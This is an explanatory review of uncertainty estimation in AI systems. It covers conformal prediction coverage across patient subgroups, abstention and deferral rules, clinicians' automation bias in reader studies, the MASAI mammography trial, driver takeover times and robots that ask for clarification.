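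End-to-end driving replaces most of the chain with one network that goes from camera images to a planned path. *SUPER-AD* (2025) reports that such systems have high calibration errors and that their planners have no way to recognise an ambiguous or poorly visible scene. It proposes that the network also produce an overhead map marking areas as drivable, not drivable or uncertain, so that the planner can avoid the uncertain ones. According to *Mimir* (2025), ensembles can detect when a driving plan is based on unfamiliar conditions and help the car recover, but they make deployment much more expensive.

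An end-to-end driving system endangers pedestrians when it assigns high confidence to a plan even though its perception of the scene is poor. It therefore needs an uncertainty estimate that rises in such scenes and makes the car slow down. Benchmark results can show that this is possible, but not how well any commercial system does it.

### Language models that guess

A question about a fact a language model has not learned is also a kind of unfamiliar input, and the safe response is to decline. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and declined questions. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

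The rate is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model gets wrong rather than declines, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 60%. It gives 240 wrong answers and declines 160 questions. Another model answers only 300 correctly but has a rate of 10%, so it gives 70 wrong answers and declines 630 questions. When they answer, the first model is right 71% of the time and the second 81%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero but would be useless.

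The test also doesn't measure calibration, because it records whether a model declines to answer, not how probable the model rates its answer. The large differences still suggest that a leading model doesn't have to guess often. If a nurse asks about a drug dose, a guess can look just like a correct answer, so a hospital should know how often a model is wrong as well as how much it knows. General factual questions can't measure that error rate for a hospital ward or for a robot's instructions. Developers would have to measure it on questions people ask in those settings, including some the model ought to decline.

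## Are uncertainty estimates equally reliable for every group of people?

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage across all patients, and this average, like an overall calibration figure, can hide a failure in one group. Suppose a model's prediction sets contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the population, and for 72% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but a patient in the smaller group is 3.5 times as likely to get a set without the correct diagnosis. A hospital can discover this only by measuring coverage within each group, known as group coverage.

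Coverage can fall furthest in small groups. At 90% coverage, uncertainty estimates miss the true answer for 100 of 1,000 patients. A group of 500 would still have 80% coverage if it included all 100 of those patients, but a group made up of only those 100 would have zero coverage.

### High-risk patients in two Alzheimer's cohorts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used records of 400 people from the ADNI research cohort and 658 from the OASIS-3 cohort. A neural network used data from a single visit to predict protein levels, brain measurements and cognitive test scores up to four years later, and conformal prediction put a band around each forecast. A later visit counted as covered only if every marker fell inside its band.

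Before looking at coverage, the researchers chose the highest-risk subgroup for each of nine traits, such as people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. For sex, where neither group was clearly at higher risk, they chose men. One trait was missing from OASIS-3, which left 17 pairs of cohort and trait, or 68 combinations with two networks and two coverage targets. They tried two standard methods on each combination, calibrating one band on everyone and calibrating a separate band for each subgroup. The table gives some results for one network on ADNI with a 90% target.

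| Subgroup (visits tested) | One band for everyone | Separate bands | Repaired bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (277) | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over (103) | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-White (81) | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Two copies of APOE4 (45) | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| More severe dementia (40) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

In 57 of the 68 combinations, a standard method fell more than one percentage point short of its target for the high-risk subgroup, while overall coverage stayed at the target. The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to the shared band, but the detailed results do not support that. The shared band fell short for 44% of the high-risk subgroups, and the separate bands fell short for 71%.

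With the shared band, coverage was on average 6.1 points too low for subgroups defined by genetic risk or disease severity (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall was 0.0 points (−1.9 to 1.7) for subgroups defined by sex, age, education or race. Despite this average, coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education. Some subgroups are so small that one visit changes coverage by more than 2 points.

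Other Alzheimer's models show a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) found that shared bands for brain volume covered too few patients in some groups defined by diagnosis and APOE4 status. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports coverage of 96% to 97% for men, women and White patients, above the 90% target. An audit limited to sex and race could therefore miss that a model's bands cover too few of the sickest patients.

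### Too few patients, or larger errors

Zhong and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. One is that separate bands fail when a subgroup has too few calibration patients. With n patients, a band as wide as the k-th smallest calibration error covers a new patient with probability k/(n + 1), by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. The widest finite band uses the largest error, so its coverage is n/(n + 1). Four patients give 80% coverage, nine give 90%, and 19 give 95%. With fewer than 19, the textbook rule for 95% coverage makes the band infinitely wide. An infinite band is useless to a doctor, so the researchers used the largest error instead and accepted the lower coverage. Measured coverage typically matched the formula to within 0.2 percentage points.

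Calibrating each group separately can make coverage worse because it leaves few people in each group. Each calibration set had only about 73 people, whom the researchers split by subgroup and by length of forecast. The 56% coverage for people with two copies of APOE4 is about what the formula gives for one or two calibration patients. A band based on so few people can also be misleadingly narrow. In one rare subgroup, the separate band was a fifth as wide as the shared one, even though the forecasts there were the least reliable.

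The shared band is calibrated on plenty of patients, but it fails when the model's errors are larger for a subgroup than for other people. The 92% and 72% in the opening example would arise if errors followed a bell curve in both groups and were 1.6 times as large in the smaller one. Adding more patients in the same proportions would not help, because the band already has the right width for the population as a whole. The smaller group needs a band about 52% wider to reach 90%, while the larger group would still reach 90% with one 6% narrower.

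The repair has three steps:

1. Calibrate a separate band for each subgroup, so that patients with larger errors get wider bands.
2. Pool calibration data. The researchers trained the network ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the patients, so every patient had a forecast from a network that had not trained on them. Calibrating on nine of these tenths raised the typical number of visits per subgroup and forecast length from about 17 to 78.
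3. Never let a subgroup's band be narrower than the shared band.

The repair raised coverage of the high-risk subgroups by an average of 4.3 percentage points compared with the shared band and 9.5 points compared with separate bands. It needs no retraining beyond the ten networks, but pooling weakens the mathematical guarantee. For a 90% target, the guaranteed overall coverage is slightly less than 80%, although measured coverage was close to 90%. The bands for people with more severe dementia also became about twice as wide. Bands that wide may be of little use for predicting how a patient will do, but they accurately reflect the limits of what the network can predict.

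The repair could not fully correct coverage for the rarest combinations of traits. Among people with both APOE4 and more severe dementia, the shared band covered only 64% of visits when the target was 90%. When the target was 95%, even the repaired band covered only about 91%. This group had about 12 calibration patients, which limits expected coverage to about 12/13, or 92%.

### Equal coverage or equal set size

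Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that every protected group should have the same coverage in *With Malice Towards None*. They predicted how much medical care 15,656 Americans would use. With intervals of the same width for everyone, coverage was 92.0% for non-White people and 87.1% for White people. Calibrating the groups separately brought both to about 90% and made the intervals for White people 15% wider than those for non-White people. Both groups had thousands of members, so small sample size was not a problem.

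Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether equal coverage leads to equally good decisions. They recruited 600 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks: naming someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, or recognising the emotion in a voice recording. For each task, 50 people worked without help and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets aimed at 90% coverage. The first group's sets used a single threshold, the second's were calibrated to give equal coverage by age or gender, and the third's came from a method that fixes the average number of options over everyone. Each participant answered 50 questions, giving 30,000 answers in total.

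The researchers measured how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group of people shown in the task. They divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a disparity of 1 means all groups benefited equally. The figures in brackets are the largest differences between groups in the average number of options.

| Task | Single threshold | Equal coverage | Fixed overall average size |
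|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 (0.75) | 1.51 (3.16) | 1.11 (1.10) |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 (0.03) | 1.33 (0.43) | 1.34 (0.01) |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 (0.07) | 1.28 (0.71) | 1.02 (0.12) |

Equal coverage increased disparity in all three tasks compared with a single threshold, probably because a model can cover a hard-to-classify group more often only by adding options to its sets, and larger sets help people less. With equal-coverage sets, the odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people but fell by 9% for those of older people, though the fall was not statistically significant.

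Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend making set sizes equal across groups instead. Their evidence is weaker here, because no participants saw sets deliberately made equal in size for each group. They base the recommendation on a correlation across the experiments, and the biography task does not fit it. In that task, the fixed-average sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet disparity was as high as with equal coverage.

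*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced the participants with language models and added a fourth task, predicting income. Across five ways of making the sets, smaller gaps in coverage went with more unequal benefits in every task, and smaller gaps in set size went with more equal ones. These are again correlations, and the language models matched people only roughly. In the biography task, the largest benefit exceeded the smallest by 12% with people, and equal coverage raised this to 33%. With a language model, equal coverage raised it only from 6.9% to 8.1%.

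These results are evidence against treating equal coverage as proof that a system is fair, but they don't make equal size a safe replacement. For intervals, equal size means equal width, which gave Romano and colleagues unequal coverage (92.0% and 87.1%). If the model stays the same, a harder group can have sets as small as everyone else's only if its sets omit the truth more often or the other group's sets contain needless options. Romano and colleagues anticipated the objection that unequal widths are unfair. They replied that a wider interval shows decision-makers that the model's predictions are less certain for a group, which may prompt them to collect better data, and that equal widths would hide this uncertainty.

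Both groups can benefit even when there is a disparity between them. In the biography task, equal-coverage sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 91% for women's biographies and 44% for men's, compared with no help. The task also differed from medical diagnosis. The participants were not experts, they had to pick one answer, and all mistakes counted equally. A doctor can respond to a long list of possible diagnoses by ordering another test, and overlooking a cancer missing from the list may do far more harm than other mistakes.

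The better standard depends on how the set will be used. If a car avoids every place where a pedestrian might go, coverage determines how often the pedestrian is inside the predicted region, while the region's size mainly affects how much the car slows down. Coverage should then be at least as high for children as for adults, even if the children's regions are larger. If people choose quickly from a list, its length matters more. For safety-critical uses, the most defensible rule seems to be to require a minimum coverage for every group and also report set sizes, so that developers can see which groups the model helps least.

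Both measures can still mislead within a group. If 10% of a group is ill and every prediction set contains only "healthy", the group has 90% coverage although the sets are wrong for every ill patient. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome, but shows that this generally conflicts with equal coverage for whole groups. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) calibrated separately for women's and men's biographies and still found a 16.1-point gap between them within one occupation. Shifting the scores within occupations cut the largest gap to 9.0 points and kept the guarantee for each gender.

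Average set sizes can hide differences between groups in the same way. Suppose group A's sets average 1 diagnosis for easy cases and 3 for hard ones, and group B's average 1.5 and 3.5. If half of A's cases are hard but only a quarter of B's are, both groups average 2 overall, even though patients in group B get longer lists on average for both kinds of case.

### Who benefits when a model abstains

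Letting a model withhold uncertain answers usually raises its accuracy on the rest. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that the benefit can be very uneven across groups. They used five data sets in which networks rely on shortcuts, including 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

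Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the networks answered fewer cases. On a task with pairs of sentences, when the network answered only half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On the X-rays, accuracy for the worst group first rose and then fell. On photographs of celebrities it fell throughout, because the network's confidence was higher for its wrong answers in that group than for its right ones.

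An invented example shows how this happens. Each answer has a score equal to the network's confidence, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Zero confidence means the network rates both possible answers equally likely. In this example, the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of three groups, and the network gives its answer only when its confidence is at least 1.

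| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy when answering everything | 84% | 60% | 31% |
| Share of cases answered after abstaining | 52% | 33% | 38% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 96% | 68% | 18% |

Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general kind, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the network starts above 50% and lowers it if the network starts below. Abstention still reduces the number of wrong answers in every group, including group C, where they fall from 69 per 100 cases to 31. The danger is that doctors may trust the remaining answers because they assume the doubtful ones have been removed. Any delay also affects group B more than group A, since 67 of every 100 cases in group B wait for a person, compared with 48 in group A.

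The researchers partly remedied this by using GroupDRO to train for the worst group before letting the model abstain. As the model abstained more, accuracy then rose for the worst group too, nearly as fast as under a rule that treats groups equally, though small gaps remained on the X-rays. GroupDRO requires group labels during training. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) lists later methods that build a fairness constraint into abstention. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an earlier method for fair deferral also needed to know each new patient's group, and existing fairness benchmarks do not cover deferral.

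Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, object to abstention on other grounds. They analysed lending and predictions of reoffending under UK law, and argue that abstention puts people into two tracks, one with the model's help and a slower, less consistent one without it. If the model is more often uncertain about a minority, members of that minority are more often put in the slower track. They prefer to show every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this leads to better decisions. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that the mix of cases a model defers to people also affects how accurately people judge them.

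### Calibrating without group labels

Many hospitals do not record skin tone or disability, and a car has no record of a pedestrian's age. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that does not need such labels and instead groups patients by how wrong the network tends to be about them.

The method learns a few typical patterns of error from training data, then uses the network's internal signals to describe each patient as a mixture of these patterns. The mixture gives an expected distribution of errors for that patient. The method converts each possible diagnosis's error score into a percentile of this distribution and applies ordinary split conformal prediction to the percentiles. For example, an error score of 0.6 might be at the 70th percentile for a patient whose scans are usually hard to read,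 but at the 95th for one whose scans are usually easy. With a cut-off at the 90th percentile, the diagnosis stays in the first patient's prediction set but not the second's.

The table shows how far group coverage was from the 90% target, averaged over groups and 20 runs, with average set sizes in brackets. The hospital records were grouped by race, gender and insurance status. The breast tissue images, which came without demographic data, were split into four groups by diagnosis.

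| Method | Hospital records | Breast tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 27.1 points (1.23) | 15.7 points (2.89) |
| Learning which groups to protect | 0.5 points (1.17) | 7.4 points (2.96) |
| New method | 0.8 points (1.11) | 6.2 points (2.22) |

The main competing method, from *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026), searches for groups with poor coverage and protects them explicitly. It did slightly better on the hospital records, but the new method did better on the tissue images and produced smaller prediction sets on both. The improvement over ordinary conformal prediction on the hospital records is probably overstated, because ordinary conformal prediction's overall coverage varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The measure also counts coverage above 90% as an error, even though higher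 coverage gives a group more protection.

The new method guarantees coverage only on average. A group's coverage can fall below 90% by as much as the largest difference between the distribution of its percentiles and everyone's, and nothing limits that difference in advance. On a set of nursery school applications, where the researchers deliberately made one group's data scarce and noisy, groups' coverage still missed the target by an average of 11.8 percentage points. A developer can use the method without group labels, but needs them for a set of test patients to check whether it worked.

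## What do people do with a machine's report of uncertainty?

An uncertainty estimate protects someone only if it changes what a person or a machine does next. If a radiologist accepts a finding scored at 55% as readily as one scored at 99%, the patient is no safer than if the software had shown no score. Experiments with doctors show that people often follow wrong advice and sometimes ignore good advice, and that showing a probability does not reliably fix either problem.

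### Following wrong advice and wasting good advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of disregarding output that would have helped. One cause is alarm fatigue, when staff stop responding to alarms because most are false. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that about 88% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false. A nurse who ignored every alert would usually be right, but would miss the patients who needed treatment.

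Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured how strongly wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

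| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice because real systems make fewer mistakes and the radiologists knew no patient would be affected. The two columns also cover different mammograms, some of which may have been harder than others.

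A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the marks and 39% with them. They seem to have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy.

Developers often suggest that explanations of a model's predictions would help doctors spot its bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to HealthDay News (2023), clinicians read nine accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two of the patients without AI as a baseline. MDedge reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations alongside the model's predictions and 231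 saw predictions alone. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example by making one overestimate the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (pslhub, 2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a normal model and explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a biased model. Explanations did not make up for the bias. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, cites a similar result for a model that was mostly right. The model raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, an increase that could be due to chance.

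Recent studies with language models show the same weakness. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents assessed 15 invented breast cases. They chose the right next step in 84% of cases when the model's risk estimate matched the evidence and in 67% when it did not. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed (91% and 89%), so accuracy among the less experienced must have fallen from about 77% to 45%. The residents had rated the misleading estimates as less trustworthy, which suggests that noticing a problem with an estimate is not always enough to correct for it.

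Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. Those whose model gave advice with serious planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave advice with no planted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

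Under-reliance is harder to prove, but one result suggests it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, yet GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected correct suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

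AI can still help doctors. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, software led inexperienced doctors to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to abandon a correct diagnosis in 1.5% of cases. A reliable warning in the latter cases would have prevented much of the harm without losing the benefit.

### Does showing the uncertainty help?

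Dratsch suggested countering automation bias by showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. However, *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) points out that a clinician may not know whether a probability is high or low without seeing the figures for other patients. For example, a 9% risk of cancer sounds small, but it is alarming if most patients are given a risk of 1%.

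In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) divided 600 people into four equal groups and asked each person to label 16 photographs, most of them distorted by effects such as blur, snow or frost. One group had no help. The other three saw the network's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set. The table gives accuracy on distorted photographs that were hard for the network, split by the average size of the prediction set.

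| Display | Sets of about 30 labels | Sets of about 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 24% | 52% |
| Top answer | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten answers | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

In the first column, the set nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help. In the second column, it made no difference, and the other two displays lowered accuracy. The top ten answers included the right one for only 20% of the photographs in the second column, and people apparently chose from the list anyway. On distorted photographs that were easy for the network, the order reversed, with accuracy at 90% for the top answer, 86% for the top ten and 80% for the set. This was probably because the extra options distracted people from an answer that was already right.

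A hospital could therefore do better by adapting the display to each case than by using the same one for all. It could show a single answer when the model is reliable, a short set of answers when several are plausible, and no answer when the set becomes very long. But the software must distinguish these situations, which is hardest when the inputs are unfamiliar.

Another limitation of prediction sets is that their guarantee applies to the whole set and doesn't show how likely each option in it is. A doctor who sees "pneumonia or heart failure" can't tell whether the chances are equal or 95 to 5. For this reason, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a set is not defined. Sets can still be useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), by Cresswell and colleagues, found that people were more accurate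 with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage.

One answer from a language model can contain many claims with different levels of uncertainty, so designers must also choose whether to show uncertainty for the whole answer or for its parts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical training eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could check them through links or a web search before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word.

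| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers correct | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 67% | 56% |
| The whole answer | 62% | 66% | No significant change |
| Each step | 65% | 67% | 32% |
| Each word | 65% | 73% | No significant change |

No display improved accuracy. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model about six points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Showing uncertainty for each step made people check less, perhaps because the detailed diagram already felt like a check. The researchers deliberately kept the overconfidence typical of such models in the uncertainty estimates, so the experiment does not show whether better estimates would help.

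Wording can matter as much as the level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

Several medical studies have measured clinicians' trust or confidence, which are poor indicators of whether their decisions are correct. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine doctors reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on scans. When uncertainty was displayed, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and spent 39 seconds on each review instead of 45. The shorter reviews are an improvement if the doctors saved time on good outlines, but dangerous if they checked bad ones less carefully. A study of 16 clinicians, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive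 and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), found that AI help significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

Clinicians want different responses to different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about AI that prescribes drugs. In a case where the evidence was ambiguous, 71% preferred a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to abstain. In a case where the system lacked relevant knowledge, 37% preferred the options and 47% wanted it to abstain. These preferences do not show which display leads to better prescriptions. A more direct test is under way in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 50-participant trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences. It examines whether colour-coded confidence signals, together with information about the model's general accuracy, make doctors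 less likely to accept wrong advice.

### Deciding which cases a person should handle

Instead of showing a doctor every estimate, a hospital can let the software decide which cases to pass on. This is called deferral. The simplest version routes cases by score. Kompa and colleagues describe a rule that assigns a cost of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The model should therefore abstain whenever

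1 − p > α.

With α set to 0.1, the model answers only when its confidence p is at least 90%, and defers all other cases to a person. This rule works well only if p is calibrated, and it assumes that people handle every deferred case equally safely.

But people find some cases harder than others. A rule that takes this into account defers when

1 − p > e + c,

where e is the expert's chance of being wrong on that case and c is the cost of the expert's time. The example below sets c to zero.

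| | Scan type A | Scan type B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of being right | 75% | 92% |
| Radiologist's chance of being right | 65% | 99% |
| Who decides with a 90% score threshold | Radiologist | Model |
| Who decides when the rule includes the radiologist's errors | Model | Radiologist |

With 100 scans of each type, the score threshold leads to 35 + 8 = 43 mistakes and the second rule to 25 + 1 = 26. Developers can train the model and the deferral rule together by giving the network an extra output, "defer", and rewarding that output when the expert's recorded answer is right. The network's training can then focus on the cases the expert tends to get wrong. This method requires the expert's answers on many training cases, as well as the correct ones. The rule may stop working when a new radiologist arrives, or when the same radiologist becomes tired or starts to see only difficult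 scans.

Cases can also be routed the other way, from an unsure person to the machine. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists had an AUROC of 0.830 alone and 0.840 when they saw the AI's interpretation. Using the AI's opinion only where the radiologist was uncertain gave 0.843. The AI alone reached 0.859, and combining its scores with the radiologists' gave 0.884. The radiologists and the AI clearly had complementary information, but showing radiologists the AI's output captured little of the possible gain.

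*Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues that an advisory model should make a recommendation only when it is confident enough, because doctors have to verify each suggestion. The eye-tracking study shows a risk in this approach, since readers who saw no mark found fewer cancers. A blank screen could mean "healthy" or "uncertain", so a model that withholds a recommendation should display a message such as "not assessed".

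Deferral also depends on people keeping the skills to handle the cases they receive. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI that marks growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% after. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

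### A risk score that assigned radiologists

The best evidence that score-based routing can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

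| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (2025) reports that radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. This alone would not prove a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening missed and which were found before the next round or within two years.

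Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. It showed that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the new method no worse. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

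MASAI tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. It also provides no evidence that the score is calibrated, because routing only needs most cancers to fall in the top category, even if that category doesn't correspond to a known probability. The score measured the risk of cancer, not the AI's uncertainty. If the AI wrongly gave a mammogram with an unfamiliar kind of tumour a low score of 2, the image would have gone to a single radiologist.

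The higher sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). These results are reassuring for age and breast density, but they don't show whether women of different ethnic backgrounds benefit equally, or whether a score of 10 means the same risk in each group.

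A hospital also can't assume that the result applies to every version of the software. MASAI used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. This was an improvement, but it shows that an update can change which women get a second reader even when the written routing rule stays the same.

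### Handing control back to a driver

A radiologist can look at a doubtful scan again, but a driver may have only seconds. At Level 3 of the SAE scale, a car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The driver must then look up, put their hands on the wheel, understand the traffic and choose an action. Drivers can do the first two quickly and still steer the wrong way because they have not understood the situation.

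Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 people took to resume control in a simulator at 70 mph, without an emergency. The median driver took 4.6 seconds, during which a car at that speed covers about 143 metres. The median was 6.1 seconds (about 190 metres) when drivers were reading, and the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds (about 800 metres). *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), which combined 129 studies, found that people react faster in urgent situations but more slowly with a device in their hands.

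These times make a takeover request unsuitable for many sudden hazards. If a car at 70 mph detects an object it can't identify 100 metres ahead, it will reach the object in 3.2 seconds, before most of the drivers in the simulator would have taken over. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. Requests work better for conditions that a car can predict, such as the end of a motorway or approaching heavy rain. Even then, the car needs a way to slow down and stop safely if the driver does not respond.

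Alerting people at the first sign of doubt gives them more time but causes more false alarms, which can lead to alarm fatigue. A driver may also not know what the car has failed to detect. The National Academies recommend that designers work through scenarios in which users misunderstand the situation, and design warnings that correct the misunderstanding. A driver learns much less from "take over" than from "object ahead not identified", although the longer message takes longer to read.

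### Robots that ask for help

A household robot can often stop to ask a question and wait for the answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask. A language model turns an instruction into a short list of possible actions and gives each a probability. Developers calibrate a cut-off on example tasks for which they know what the user wanted. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out, and if several do, it asks the person to choose.

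Suppose someone tells a care robot "bring me my tablets" and there are two boxes on the table. The model gives the blue box a score of 0.48, the white box 0.41 and everything else 0.11. With a cut-off of 0.25, both boxes are in the set, so the robot asks which one. If the person had said "the tablets in the blue box", the blue box might have scored 0.93 and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

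With a 90% target, the set contains the intended action in at least 90% of tasks on average, so the robot chooses correctly at least that often if people answer its questions correctly. People sometimes answer wrongly, as the remote assistant did in telling a Waymo car that a school bus was not loading children. If the robot asks in 40% of tasks and one answer in 20 is wrong, the success rate could drop by two percentage points. The guarantee also requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. It covers what the user meant, not whether the action is safe, so a robot could pick the blue box someone wants without asking, even though the tablets in it are out of date.

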